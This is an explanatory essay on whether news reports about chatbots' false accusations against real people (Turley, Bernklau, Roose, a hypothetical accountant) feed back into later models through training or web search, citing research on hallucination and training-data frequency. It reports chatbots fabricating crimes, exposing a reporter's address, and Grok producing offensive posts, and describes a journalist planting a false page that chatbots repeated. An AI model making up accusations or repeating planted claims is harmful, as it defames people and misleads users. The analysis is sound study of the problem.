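# How News Coverage of a Model's False Claims Can Entrench Them in Later Models

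## How a report about a chatbot's error reaches a later model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini run on these models, and they sometimes make false statements about real people, including accusations of crimes. According to The Washington Post's *ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts* (2023), ChatGPT once made up an accusation against the law professor Jonathan Turley, putting him on a list of scholars who had sexually harassed someone. Journalists report such errors, usually to tell readers that the accusation is false.

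A fabricated claim is a false statement about a real person that a model produced without any source. Its coverage is the news reports, columns and reposts that describe it. Developers train new models on text from the web, so coverage of one model's error can end up in the next model's training data. Coverage puts the person's name beside the accusation, perhaps for the first time in public, but it also includes the denial. It isn't obvious whether the accusation or the denial will affect a later model more.

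### How a model learns, and why it guesses

Training starts by cutting text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) over all the tokens wᵢ in the training text. This sum doesn't measure whether a sentence is true, so the model learns to predict false sentences in the same way as true ones.

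Pretraining is the first and largest round of training. Most companies keep their training recipes private, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives one in full. The team pretrained its models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and added a shorter stage on long documents. It then finetuned them, which means training them further on a much smaller set of texts: worked examples of good answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and exercises with a reward for success. A model gets most of what it can recall about the world from pretraining, while finetuning mostly shapes how it answers.

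Unlike training, retrieval doesn't change the model's weights. When a user asks a question, the chatbot's software searches the web, fetches some pages and places their text in the model's input along with the question.

Why would a model produce a crime that nobody committed? Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace false statements to the statistics of pretraining. They start from an easier task than writing, which is sorting plausible statements into valid ones and errors. Any pretrained model can do this sorting after a fashion: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then prove that

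error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, a quantity they argue is small after pretraining. Take birthdays. No pattern connects a name to a date, so a model that never saw the date cannot sort right from wrong, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. The bound then forces errors. A related result concerns facts that turn up exactly once in the training text: if a fifth of birthday facts do, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of them wrong. All this holds even when the training text contains no errors.

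Finetuning could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues point out that most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so models score better by guessing. They asked an open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

The theorem predicts that a model will get obscure people wrong, but not that its mistakes will be accusations. The words that tend to appear near a name or profession in print explain the accusations, and they put people whose work brings them close to crime more at risk. Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer, gives this explanation in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) for Copilot's false statements that the German court reporter Martin Bernklau had committed the kinds of crime whose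 trials he covered.

### An accountant and an embezzlement

Ida Quellmarsh is a hypothetical small-town accountant whose name appears online in a professional directory and almost nowhere else. A prospective client asks a chatbot who she is. The model's training data contains almost nothing about her but a lot of text about accountants who made the news, many of whom had stolen something. The model produces a fluent paragraph in which she was convicted of embezzling from a charity.

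At this point the claim exists only in one chat window. The client tells the accountant about it, she complains to the local newspaper, and a reporter writes a story under the headline "Chatbot falsely brands accountant an embezzler". The reporter can hardly explain what happened without repeating the accusation, so the story becomes the first public document to contain both "Quellmarsh" and "embezzler".

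Other sites then pick up the story. Some copy it, some rewrite it, a columnist uses it as an example, and people post the headline with a joke. A few of these versions drop the denial or move it to the last line. How much the copies matter depends on how developers prepare their data. Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates across their whole collection, which would reduce the number of identical reposts. They also repeated text that scored high for quality, which might well include a carefully edited newspaper article. Versions that newsrooms put into their own words are much like paraphrases, and these could have more effect than exact copies. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained some models on exact copies of invented biographies and others on paraphrases. When the biographies were repeated many times, the larger model was better at supplying a detail from the name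 alone if it had trained on paraphrases.

Next, a crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically, collects the articles. OpenAI runs GPTBot for training material and OAI-SearchBot for search results, and site owners can refuse each separately. If a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. The newspaper could refuse GPTBot, but that would not cover reposts on other sites.

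Months later a developer pretrains a new model on a collection that includes some of this coverage. Whether the coverage affects the model is uncertain, because a dozen articles are very little among trillions of tokens. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of repetitions left a weaker memory in a larger collection. Their 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion tokens, filled in missing personal details with close to 100% accuracy after 16 repetitions when the prompt contained most of the rest of the biography. Given only the name, it did much worse. Sixteen repetitions in 100 billion tokens is the same proportion as about 940 in Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion. A local story would not be repeated that often, but one carried by newspapers around the world might be. This rough scaling probably overestimates the repetitions needed for big commercial models, since larger models memorise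 after fewer.

When a text appears in training also affects how well a model retains it. In the same experiments, texts that Wei and colleagues inserted only during the first quarter of pretraining had faded from the model's memory by the end, while texts inserted only in the last quarter were retained better than texts spread evenly throughout.

Finally another client asks the new model about Ida Quellmarsh.

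Developers have seen published material about one model reappear in a later one. Anthropic described a case in the 2025 system card, a technical and safety report, for Claude Opus 4. Its researchers had earlier published an experiment in which they gave a model a fictional backstory involving a chicken producer called Jones Foods. About 150,000 transcripts from that experiment entered the new model's pretraining data without the instructions that explained the fiction. An early version of Claude Opus 4 then sometimes referred to Jones Foods as though the company had been involved in its training. Anthropic believes the transcripts were the cause and that their number and distinctive format contributed. Further training aimed at the problem removed most but not all of the behaviour. The case is poor evidence of how likely this is to happen to the accountant, since no accountant will be the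 subject of 150,000 documents. But it does show that published material can reach a later model this way, and the transcripts without their instructions are comparable to a repost that leaves out the denial.

### The shortcut through search

Retrieval can skip most of these steps. If the second client's chatbot searches the web, it can find the newspaper story on the day of publication, with no new model involved.

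The BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed how quickly chatbots can pick up a false claim by planting one himself. He published a page on his own website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place at a contest that never took place. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating it, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He then wrote a BBC article exposing the trick. When a Business Insider journalist tried to take his title with an invented contest of her own, a chatbot still named him as champion. Germain guesses that his BBC article helped, because it repeated the claim while calling it untrue.

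Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, also written after the BBC article, reported different results. Google's AI summary no longer named any journalist and, when pressed, described a case of misinformation. ChatGPT mentioned Germain's title only after further prompting, and dismissed it. The coverage may have supplied that correction, or the companies may have intervened; Gizmodo suspected an update. Although a person planted this claim, a search-connected chatbot retrieves the resulting web pages in much the same way as pages about a claim that a model invented.

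Retrieval can also bring a model's past output back to the model itself. In a July 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, explained why Grok 4 gave an odd answer when asked for its surname. The model had no surname, so it searched the web and picked up a viral meme about Grok having called itself "MechaHitler". xAI addressed the problem by changing the standing instructions that accompany each question, which did not require retraining.

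### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

A later model can "repeat the accusation" in several ways. It may state as fact that Quellmarsh is a convicted embezzler, or it may state that a chatbot once falsely accused her. It may also do either unprompted, when the second client has asked only for a good local accountant. Even an accurate statement, such as "there is no evidence that she embezzled anything", may drive a client away if the model volunteers it.

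This distinction matters because the same answer can have different causes. Copilot later answered questions about Bernklau by explaining that the accusations were false. According to Nieman Lab, Microsoft had engineered this automatic response, though it looks like something a model learned from the coverage. The case of the journalist Kevin Roose may be an example of unprompted association. In 2023 he published a widely read account of a disturbing conversation with Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In a column excerpted by Longreads, Roose describes how a version of Meta's Llama 3, released more than a year later, answered a neutral question about him with a rant ending "I hate Kevin Roose." He suspects that his story caused it. He may be right, but a single screenshot from a user isn't enough to confirm it, and hostility towards a person is not a false claim about him.

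False documents can also affect a model's choices in ways that none of these answers would reveal. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents and matched copies on truthful ones. They then asked the models about the fact directly and had them play a card game in which the right choice depended on it. The models trained on false documents gave the false answer at least 95.8% of the time when asked directly, but in the game their rate of false choices was only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points higher than that of the truthful copies. Training on truthful corrections then restored the correct direct answer but did not correct the game choices. So a model might deny that Quellmarsh embezzled anything and still rank her lower in a list of recommended accountants.

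### Repetition or correction

One might expect news coverage to make later models more likely to repeat the error. Before the coverage, no document linked the woman's name to embezzlement, and the accusation was one of many guesses the model might have made. It could have told another user that she was a prize-winning gardener. After the coverage, the only substantial texts about her are about embezzlement, and the word "falsely" in a headline is a small part of them.

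It is equally reasonable to expect the coverage to correct the error in the next model. On Kalai and colleagues' account, the original model guessed because it had no information about the accountant, and the coverage supplies the information that she is in good standing and that a chatbot was wrong about her. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) offers experimental evidence that models can learn from labelled falsehoods. The researchers finetuned four models on 1,611 false claims, each paired with a fact-checker's correction and mixed with a much larger set of true answers. The average rejection rate on 200 false claims outside the training set rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. Some of the improvement carried over between subjects, as a model trained on health claims alone rejected about 65% of false claims about politics and science.

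Those pairs were used in finetuning, however, with every falsehood explicitly labeled, and the claims concerned public matters already well covered in the pretraining text. News stories about an obscure woman have neither advantage. Raza and colleagues themselves warn that without clear labels "immunization becomes poison." Much of the effect therefore depends on how closely the denial stays linked to the accusation, first as people repost the story and then as the model learns from it. The two expectations are also partly compatible, since coverage could make a model more likely to mention embezzlement but less likely to state it as fact.

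### What an ideal test would compare

Researchers cannot separate these effects by asking today's chatbots about people in the news. Any answer could result from a search, a hand-written response or later finetuning, and nobody can see what the same model would have produced without the news coverage.

To isolate the effect of the coverage, researchers could pretrain the same model twice, once with the coverage and once without, and switch off retrieval for both. Wei and colleagues built their models this way. They first removed from a fixed collection any documents that matched the texts they planned to insert. They then trained standard models on that collection and matching models on the same collection with the texts added. They randomly chose how many times each text appeared, from 0 to 256. The insertions made up less than 0.1% of the training data and did not reduce the models' general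 abilities. The inserted texts included biographies and court cases, but no news reports denying an accusation.

A version of this experiment for the accountant's case would use many invented people. Some would get realistic coverage that includes the denial, some the same articles with the denial cut, and some articles of equal length about something harmless. The harmless articles would help separate the effect of the accusation from the effect of becoming better known. The researchers would vary how many reposts there are and when in training they appear. Before and after finetuning, they would ask each model directly about the crime, ask it an open question about who the person is, and give it a decision in which the person's honesty matters.

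The comparison is expensive to make with large models because it requires training at least two of them. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training their 32-billion-parameter model at about $2.75 million. Wei and colleagues used models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, which a university can afford, but this leaves some doubt about whether their results apply to the chatbots that people use.

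## Documented cases of people whose names became tied to a claim

Nobody has run this experiment on the name of a real person. The evidence about real people comes from a few incidents that journalists or the people concerned wrote up at the time. None includes a controlled comparison of the same model before and after the coverage, and most rest on a quoted answer or a screenshot. The sample is also skewed, because a chatbot that handles a denial correctly rarely makes the news. The cases are still useful because the time between the coverage and the repeated claim often shows whether the model got the claim from search or from training.

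### Jonathan Turley and the column that denied the accusation

At the end of March 2023, Eugene Volokh, a law professor at the University of California at Los Angeles, asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools. He asked for at least five examples, with quotes from newspaper articles. ChatGPT gave five, and the fourth was about Turley. According to the answer, Turley taught at Georgetown University, and a former student had complained about his conduct on a law school trip to Alaska. The answer included a quote from the complaint, credited to a Washington Post article dated 21 March 2018.

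The Washington Post searched for that article and found nothing. Turley teaches at George Washington University, and he wrote in *Defamed by ChatGPT* (2023) that he has never taught at Georgetown or taken students on a trip of any kind.

The request itself probably contributed a lot to this. Volokh asked for five cases, and a model that could recall only two real ones had to invent three or give him fewer than he asked for. When he checked the five answers, three appeared to be false and cited nonexistent articles in the Post, the Miami Herald and the Los Angeles Times. The Post did find a real article it had published in March 2018 that mentioned Turley. In it he talked about a former student, Michael Avenatti, the lawyer who had represented the adult-film actress Stormy Daniels against Donald Trump. Some of the invented details, such as the former student, the newspaper and the date, may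 have come from that article, but no one has tested this.

Turley published his denial in a USA Today column on 3 April. Over the next two days, the Post put Volokh's exact question to two chatbots. The free version of ChatGPT declined to answer, citing its content policy. Microsoft's Bing, which ran on OpenAI's newer model GPT-4, repeated the accusation and listed Turley's column among its sources. Oremus, one of the two reporters on the story, wrote in a thread about the test that Bing also cited several other sites' summaries of the column.

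Two days is far too short to train and release a new model, so the column can only have reached Bing through search. The column's contents probably explain how Bing turned a denial into a source for the accusation. Turley reproduced ChatGPT's output in full, including the law school, year, professor's name, quote, newspaper and date. Volokh's question asked for exactly this kind of material, and few real articles can have matched it so well. Turley's denials are in the surrounding paragraphs, and a model assembling a list of examples could copy the passage but leave them out. Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether Bing handled the page this way. If it did, quoting the chatbot accurately and at length made the column more dangerous to Turley than a loose paraphrase would have been.

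Bing probably drew the accusation from the column it cited. GPT-4 might instead have invented it independently, since OpenAI built the models behind both chatbots and may have trained them on much of the same text. Bing would then have cited the column only because it mentioned the right name. But Oremus reports that Bing's version again had Turley harassing a student on a class trip in 2018, and inventions tend to vary between attempts, as with the three different birthdays that a model gave Kalai. The Post wrote only that the coverage "appears to have led" Bing to repeat the error.

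ChatGPT's original answer also appears to have contained baseless accusations against two other law professors, whom neither Turley nor the Post named. Checking whether Bing listed them too would have been a better test. If Bing had listed Turley but not the other two, the column would almost certainly have been the cause, whereas if it had listed all three, a shared tendency in the models would have looked more likely. Neither the Post's article nor Oremus's thread records who else was on Bing's list. Asking ChatGPT again would not have helped either, because OpenAI seemed to have intervened by then.

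In the column, Turley explained that he had long ago stopped answering false claims about himself, "since repeating the allegations is enough to taint a writer or academic," but he answered this one. His column prompted the Post's article, according to Volokh's note in Reason's *Washington Post on ChatGPT Making Up Defamatory Accusations*. ChatGPT's output, or a good part of it, appears word for word on Turley's own blog, in the Post's article, in The College Fix's *ChatGPT makes up stories to accuse professors of sexual misconduct* and in the AI Incident Database, a public archive that keeps a full copy of the Post's text. Each of these pages makes clear that the accusation is false. One commenter on the blog post did not accept that the model had simply made it up, and urged Turley to track down the text linking his name to such a story, which the commenter said must exist somewhere online.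 A crawler that keeps comments would collect this one along with the denial.

Staying silent might not have protected him. Oremus mentions an Australian mayor who was threatening to sue OpenAI for defamation that same week. ChatGPT had told a constituent that the mayor had gone to prison for bribery, and the rumour spread before any lawsuit.

It is unknown whether the pages about Turley ever changed a later model's weights. The Bing test doesn't provide evidence either way, and OpenAI's later block on his name in ChatGPT would have hidden any such effect from the public.

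### Martin Bernklau and the trials he covered

Martin Bernklau had been a court reporter in the German city of Tübingen for decades and was writing a culture blog when, in 2024, he looked himself up in Copilot, Microsoft's successor to the Bing chatbot. In a television report that the video platform alugha has transcribed in English, he explains that he saw an advertisement for Copilot and typed in only his name and his town to see how his articles were being received.

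Copilot said that a 54-year-old man named Martin Bernklau had been charged with abusing children and had confessed in court. It also described him as a 37-year-old drug addict who had escaped from custody and taken a hostage, and as a dishonest undertaker who preyed on grieving women. When Bernklau asked whether he was really a convicted father, Copilot said he was and called it unfortunate that "someone with such a criminal past" had a family. It also gave out his address, his telephone number and directions to his home.

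These crimes were real, but other people had committed them. According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, Copilot gave Bernklau the roles of defendants in cases he had reported on. At this stage, the material for the false claim came from true reporting that carried his name, not from news stories about a chatbot's error.

Copilot could have linked Bernklau's name to the crimes in two ways. Thorne's explanation, in Nieman Lab, is that the link came from the model's training data. In the television programme, alugha's founder, Bernd Korz, pointed instead to search, because Copilot combines results from Bing with a model from OpenAI. If Korz is right, the model had Bernklau's articles, or pages about them, in its input when it answered.

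The details make search the more likely source of the error. An age, a district and a defendant's remorse in court are typical of a single local news story. Wei and colleagues' models did poorly at recalling such details from a name alone, even after many repetitions, and here the details would be about someone other than the person named. An article in the model's input would supply them directly. If the article withheld the defendant's name, as German court reports usually do, the reporter's byline might be the only full name on the page, which would make the confusion even more likely. The different ages could have come from different articles, but a model that was guessing would also vary the age. Thorne's account is based on how language models work in general, not on a test of Copilot. Someone with access to the underlying model could have settled much of this by asking it about Bernklau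 with search switched off, but none of the reports mentions anyone doing so.

Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, which prosecutors rejected because no real person had written the accusations. A Bavarian data protection official then contacted Microsoft, and the accusations disappeared but returned three days later. Their return suggests that Microsoft had suppressed certain answers or pages without changing the model or the old court reports. Such a fix could fail this way under either of the two explanations.

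### One denial misused, another understood

Coverage of Bernklau's story by the German public broadcaster SWR had the opposite effect to Turley's column. *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*, an article in The Decoder, reports that when its writer asked Copilot who Martin Bernklau from Germany was, Copilot drew on the SWR report and answered that an AI system had "falsely labeled him" as a child molester, an escapee and a fraudster. Perplexity, a search chatbot from another company, gave a similar answer and named Copilot as the system at fault.

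Chatbots may have become better at handling denials between April 2023 and 2024, but the questions in the two tests also differed. Volokh asked for harassers, so any page that seemed to contain one was useful, and the denial was only an obstacle. The Decoder asked about a person, so the falseness of the accusations was a large part of the answer. Nobody reported asking Bing in April 2023 just who Jonathan Turley was, and if asked, it might well have described the incident correctly. Nor did anyone report asking Copilot for a list of German journalists convicted of abuse, which would have been closer to Volokh's question.

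Microsoft had also had time to intervene, and the answer The Decoder received could have been an early form of the fixed reply Nieman Lab described in late September 2024. Intervention by Microsoft can't explain Perplexity's answer, so that answer is the best evidence in these cases that coverage can correct a chatbot's output. However, no one recorded Perplexity's answers about Bernklau from before SWR's report, and they may never have contained any accusations against him.

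The Decoder noticed that Copilot listed unrelated sources beside its correct answer, including videos about the opening of a Hitler museum, the Nuremberg trials and the footballer Per Mertesacker singing the national anthem. Only the fourth video came from Bernklau. A chatbot's list of sources is therefore weak evidence of where an answer came from, and the argument that Turley's column misled Bing has to rely more on the timing and the matching details than on the citation.

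When asked simply who Bernklau was, Copilot corrected the claim but still mentioned three crimes. On this evidence, SWR's report made the chatbots more likely to mention the claim, though less likely to assert it.

### Grok's surname

Grok 4's odd answer about its surname is the only incident in which the developer confirmed how the answer arose. The whole episode lasted a week. On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on the social network X began producing offensive posts and calling itself "MechaHitler", as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported the next day. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 12 July, xAI traced the posts to lines in Grok's standing instructions, which it had identified through experiments that included removing lines. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct",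 and another was an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was replying to. News coverage played no part in these original posts.

The joke had spread online by 13 July, when Riley Goodside posted the result of a test on Grok 4 Heavy. According to TechIssuesToday (2025), the prompt was "return your surname and no other text", and the answer was "Hitler". Other users reported the same result. Two days later xAI gave its explanation about the search and the meme.

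Five days is too short for new training on the posts, as two days was for Bing. But whatever first made Grok call itself "MechaHitler" might still have been affecting it, in which case the model could have produced the surname without finding any meme. xAI gave a different explanation, which put part of the blame on the web. That explanation deserves more weight than an outsider's guess because the company could inspect the searches Grok ran, although it also had an interest in blaming the web.

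xAI's fix is consistent with this explanation. According to Willison, xAI added an instruction that on questions about Grok's own identity "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted", and that Grok should avoid searching for answers to them. It later added "even when asked". If the surname disappeared as soon as the searches stopped, that would be good evidence that it came from the searches, and no other case here comes as close to an experiment. But xAI's statement included no test results, and the same instruction also told Grok to represent the identity it already knew, so more than one thing changed at once.

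Turley's case involved a false accusation reported with a denial, whereas Grok really had used the name in the meme. The cases are similar because there was little else to find. A search for a chatbot's surname returns whatever text comes closest, much as a search for an obscure accountant returns the one news story about her. xAI could tell Grok to trust its own knowledge about itself, but that fix does not work for questions about people. A model that relied on its own knowledge about Ida Quellmarsh would return to the guess that caused the problem.

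### Kevin Roose and a model that had never met him

The Turley and Grok cases developed too quickly for training to have played any part, and Bernklau's probably came from search. Kevin Roose's case is the only one in which news coverage could plausibly have affected a later model's weights.

Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, talked to the chatbot Sydney for two hours on Valentine's Day 2023, planning to test its limits. When he asked about its "shadow self", a psychologist's term for the hidden part of a personality, it produced dark fantasies and eventually told him to leave his wife for it. In *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, written a year later, Roose recalls that his column about the conversation led to "wall-to-wall news coverage", that members of Congress heard about it in hearings, and that somebody brewed a beer called Sydney Loves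 Kevin.

Meta's Llama 3 came out more than a year after the conversation. Sydney ran on a separate model, an early GPT-4 from OpenAI, so Llama 3 could not have inherited anything from it directly. If the Roose story affected Llama 3's answer, it most likely did so through training text. A developer had time to collect the coverage and train on it, and a model may have seen enough of it to memorise the story, since probably few stories about a private conversation have been repeated so widely.

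Still, Llama's answer doesn't match the coverage well. Sydney had declared its love for Roose, so a model repeating the story it had absorbed should have expressed love too, but the Llama screenshot showed it expressing hatred for him. If the coverage led to Llama's answer, something else must explain the change from love to hatred.

Roose's own column suggests one possible explanation, though it is a guess. He writes that after his original article Microsoft "gave Bing a lobotomy" and that other companies stripped their chatbots of anything like a strong personality. He regrets the backlash. People who had enjoyed Sydney had a reason to resent him for these changes, and a model trained on their posts could have picked up the resentment. In that case the source would be what the public wrote about Roose afterwards, more than the news reports. Another guess is that the coverage taught Llama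 a looser pattern, in which chatbots become emotional when Kevin Roose comes up, and that Llama continued the pattern with a different emotion.

Llama may be no more likely to give hostile answers about Roose than about any other well-known journalist. Vast numbers of people use chatbots, and they share strange answers rather than ordinary ones. A single screenshot also doesn't show what instructions the user gave beforehand, how many attempts it took to get the answer, or whether the software had searched the web.

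Unlike the other cases, this one can still be tested easily, because Meta released Llama 3's weights for download. A researcher could run the model without search, ask it the same neutral question several hundred times about Roose and about similarly well-known technology columnists, and then repeat the test on an older Llama model trained on text from before February 2023. The two generations differ in much besides what they contain about Roose, so the other columnists are needed to check whether the newer model is harsher about everyone. If it were harsher only about Roose, the change would be hard to explain without the news coverage.

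## What counts of words in training data predict

Testing Llama 3 on Roose could show whether news coverage changed a model, but not how much coverage that takes or whether it matters that the articles deny the accusation. Most of the relevant research starts with how often two terms appear together in the training text, which is easier to measure. Several groups have compared these counts with what models later recall, mostly using models whose training data is public.

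### Three measures and a worked example

The co-occurrence count, count(name, claim), is the number of documents that contain both a name and a claim. Some researchers count sentences instead of documents, or the fixed-length stretches of text that a model processes during training. A raw count runs high for famous people, whose names appear beside almost everything. The conditional frequency adjusts for fame by dividing by the number of documents that mention the name at all:

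conditional frequency = count(name, claim) / count(name)

Ordinary words such as "year" have a high conditional frequency with every name. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) adjusts for that too, by comparing the conditional frequency with how common the claim is in the whole collection of N documents:

PMI = log₂ [ (count(name, claim) / count(name)) ÷ (count(claim) / N) ]

A PMI of 0 means that the claim appears beside the name as often as it does overall, and each extra point doubles the ratio of the first rate to the second.

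Suppose Ida Quellmarsh's story spreads far beyond her local newspaper. Before it does, 40 web pages mention her, mostly copies of the directory entry, and none contains the word "embezzlement". The whole collection has 10 million documents, 20,000 of which contain that word. Then 300 articles appear with both her name and the word.

| | Before the coverage | After 300 articles affirming the claim | After 300 articles denying it |
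|---|---|---|---|
| Documents with her name | 40 | 340 | 340 |
| Documents with her name and "embezzlement" | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Conditional frequency | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| PMI | minus infinity | 8.8 | 8.8 |

The last two columns are identical because the formulas don't depend on how an article connects the two terms. A report of a conviction and a report of a chatbot's mistake each add one to the count.

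The denials would also put her name beside "chatbot" and "falsely", which reports of a real conviction would rarely do. So the text as a whole contains the statistics a model needs to learn that the accusation was false. But the model would have to combine several word pairs, and research on co-occurrence generally counts one pair at a time.

The same coverage would matter much less for a famous name. If 100,000 documents already mentioned a senator and none of them mentioned embezzlement, adding 300 articles that did would raise the share mentioning it to only 0.3%.

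*Beyond Math and Code* (2026) uses a count like this as a reward in training. Its system splits each sentence the model writes into two entities and a relation, discards the relation, and counts how often the words for the two entities appear near each other in Wikipedia. The developers treat the count only as a weak sign that the sentence is factual, and it may work well for everyday statements. But "Quellmarsh committed embezzlement" and "Quellmarsh was cleared of embezzlement" would probably get about the same reward, and a Wikipedia article about the chatbot's error would raise both rewards.

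### Wrong answers that follow the counts

In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) tested whether models give the answer that appears most often with the subject of a question in their training data. They took a standard set of facts covering 41 relations, such as a country's capital or a company's owner, turned each fact into an unfinished sentence ("The capital of Canada is"), and checked the model's next word. Their four main models had between 125 million and 6 billion parameters (weights), and all had trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public collection of text in which the researchers could count word pairs.

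They first tried answering without a language model, by picking the candidate that shared the most documents with the subject. When they allowed only candidates of the right kind, such as cities for a question about a capital, this method got about 60% of the facts right, matching GPT-J, the largest of the four models. This doesn't prove that GPT-J works the same way, because the candidate that appears most often with the subject is often the correct answer, which a model that had learned the fact would also give.

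Errors are more informative. In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer had appeared with the subject more often than the right one, so co-occurrence explains only some of its mistakes. For example, GPT-J completed "Bell Labs is owned by" with Google, which shared 5,167 documents with Bell Labs, when the right answer was Nokia, which shared 1,744. Among facts whose right answer appeared in only about 1% of the subject's documents, the wrong answer was the more frequent one in 95% of errors, partly because a rare right answer is easy to outnumber. Still, the wrong answers were far from random. On average, they appeared in 35% of the documents that mentioned the subject, compared with the 88% of documents mentioning Quellmarsh that would contain "embezzlement".

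Larger models got more facts right, but they still did worse on rare pairs than on common ones. Kang and Choi found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although they had to substitute counts from the Pile because OpenAI does not publish its training data.

Finetuning the open models on 70% of the facts raised their accuracy on the remaining 30%, but accuracy was again lower for the rare pairs. The models even had trouble learning facts that the finetuning data stated outright if the two terms had rarely appeared together in pretraining. This could make it hard to correct a model by finetuning it on a sentence such as "Ida Quellmarsh has never had a criminal conviction". Kang and Choi also tried removing up to half of the finetuning facts, starting with those with the highest conditional frequency. The models then memorised more of the rare facts that remained, did worse on common ones,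 and were no better at rare facts they had not seen in finetuning.

### From correlation to cause

Facts that appear often in training data may be easier to learn for reasons other than frequency, such as having been phrased in more ways. Retraining the model with different counts would test the effect of frequency directly. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, judged this too expensive and estimated the effect from existing models.

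For each subject they took the object that shared the most sentences with it and compared it with the runner-up, using the same prompt for both. They then measured how much more often the model gave the top object. A top object will tend to have a higher count as well as a higher rank, so they made the comparison within groups of pairs that had counts of similar size and averaged over the groups:

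P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over the groups z

Here Y is the event that the model gives a particular object as its answer, X is whether that object is the one that appears with the subject most often, and Z is the size of the count. The notation do(X) means setting X by intervention instead of observing it. The formula gives the causal effect only if no unmeasured factor influences both X and Y, and Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test this assumption.

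A study tested 32 models of the BERT type, which fill in a blank in a sentence. In the standard BERT model, being the object that appeared most often with the subject in the training data made a word 18.5 percentage points more likely to be the answer. The average effect was 17.8 points across 25 copies of BERT that differed only in random starting weights and the order of the data. It was 14 to 17 points in the four ALBERT models but only 5.8 in RoBERTa, whose answers depended more on which object usually appeared with the wording of the prompt. Knowledge of the facts cannot account for these results, because an imaginary model that always answered correctly would show an effect of only 0.2 points.

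The researchers deliberately wrote 194 of the prompts so that they did not match the fact, including "[X] is not located in [Y]" and "[X] is mistakenly believed to be in [Y]". In one example, the model completed "Paris is not the capital of" with "France". The worry for Quellmarsh is that a model would likewise produce the crime after her name whether the sentence accuses her or clears her. In these tests, however, the negation was in the prompt, and the training text about Paris was mostly true.

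The effect also varied widely between relations. It was about 58 points for the maker of a product and for capital cities, but only about 2 points for place of birth and field of work, and close to zero for a person's occupation. The three weakest relations are all typically about people, so an accusation resembles them more than it resembles a capital city. Elazar and colleagues suggest that an effect may be small because the model never retained the facts. BERT was tiny by current standards and may have had little capacity for facts about individuals, in which case a larger model could show a stronger effect for people too.

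A more recent paper, *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), did change the training data. It compares models that continued their pretraining on Persian text, either with all of it or without the sentences that mentioned chosen subjects. Removing those sentences cut accuracy in Persian from 96% to 48% on capitals and from 92% to 52% on continents. Accuracy on places of death was very low either way, another weak result for facts about people. The experiment is good evidence that the text caused the recall. But deleting a sentence removes both the pair of words and the statement about them, so we can't tell which of the two the model had been using.

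### How many documents it takes

A language model represents a word or name as a long list of numbers. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked when a single linear formula can turn the list for a subject into the list for the matching object, such as France into Paris and Japan into Tokyo. A linear formula multiplies the list by a fixed table of numbers and adds a fixed list. The researchers tested a formula by using it to edit the subject's list and checking whether the model then gave a different object that they had chosen.

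They did this for about two dozen relations in two OLMo models and GPT-J. For OLMo, they counted pairs in the exact stretches of text the models had trained on, about 2 trillion tokens. The formula tended to work better for relations whose pairs appeared together more often on average (r = 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The correlation was weaker with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). The formula became nearly perfect once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. It made no difference how early in training a relation reached that level.

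Three hundred articles are well short of these thresholds, but that should not reassure Quellmarsh much. The thresholds are averages over whole relations, not requirements for one name, and a model can recall a fact without any such formula. With five examples in the prompt, the larger OLMo named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although a star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average and the formula worked in only 44% of cases.

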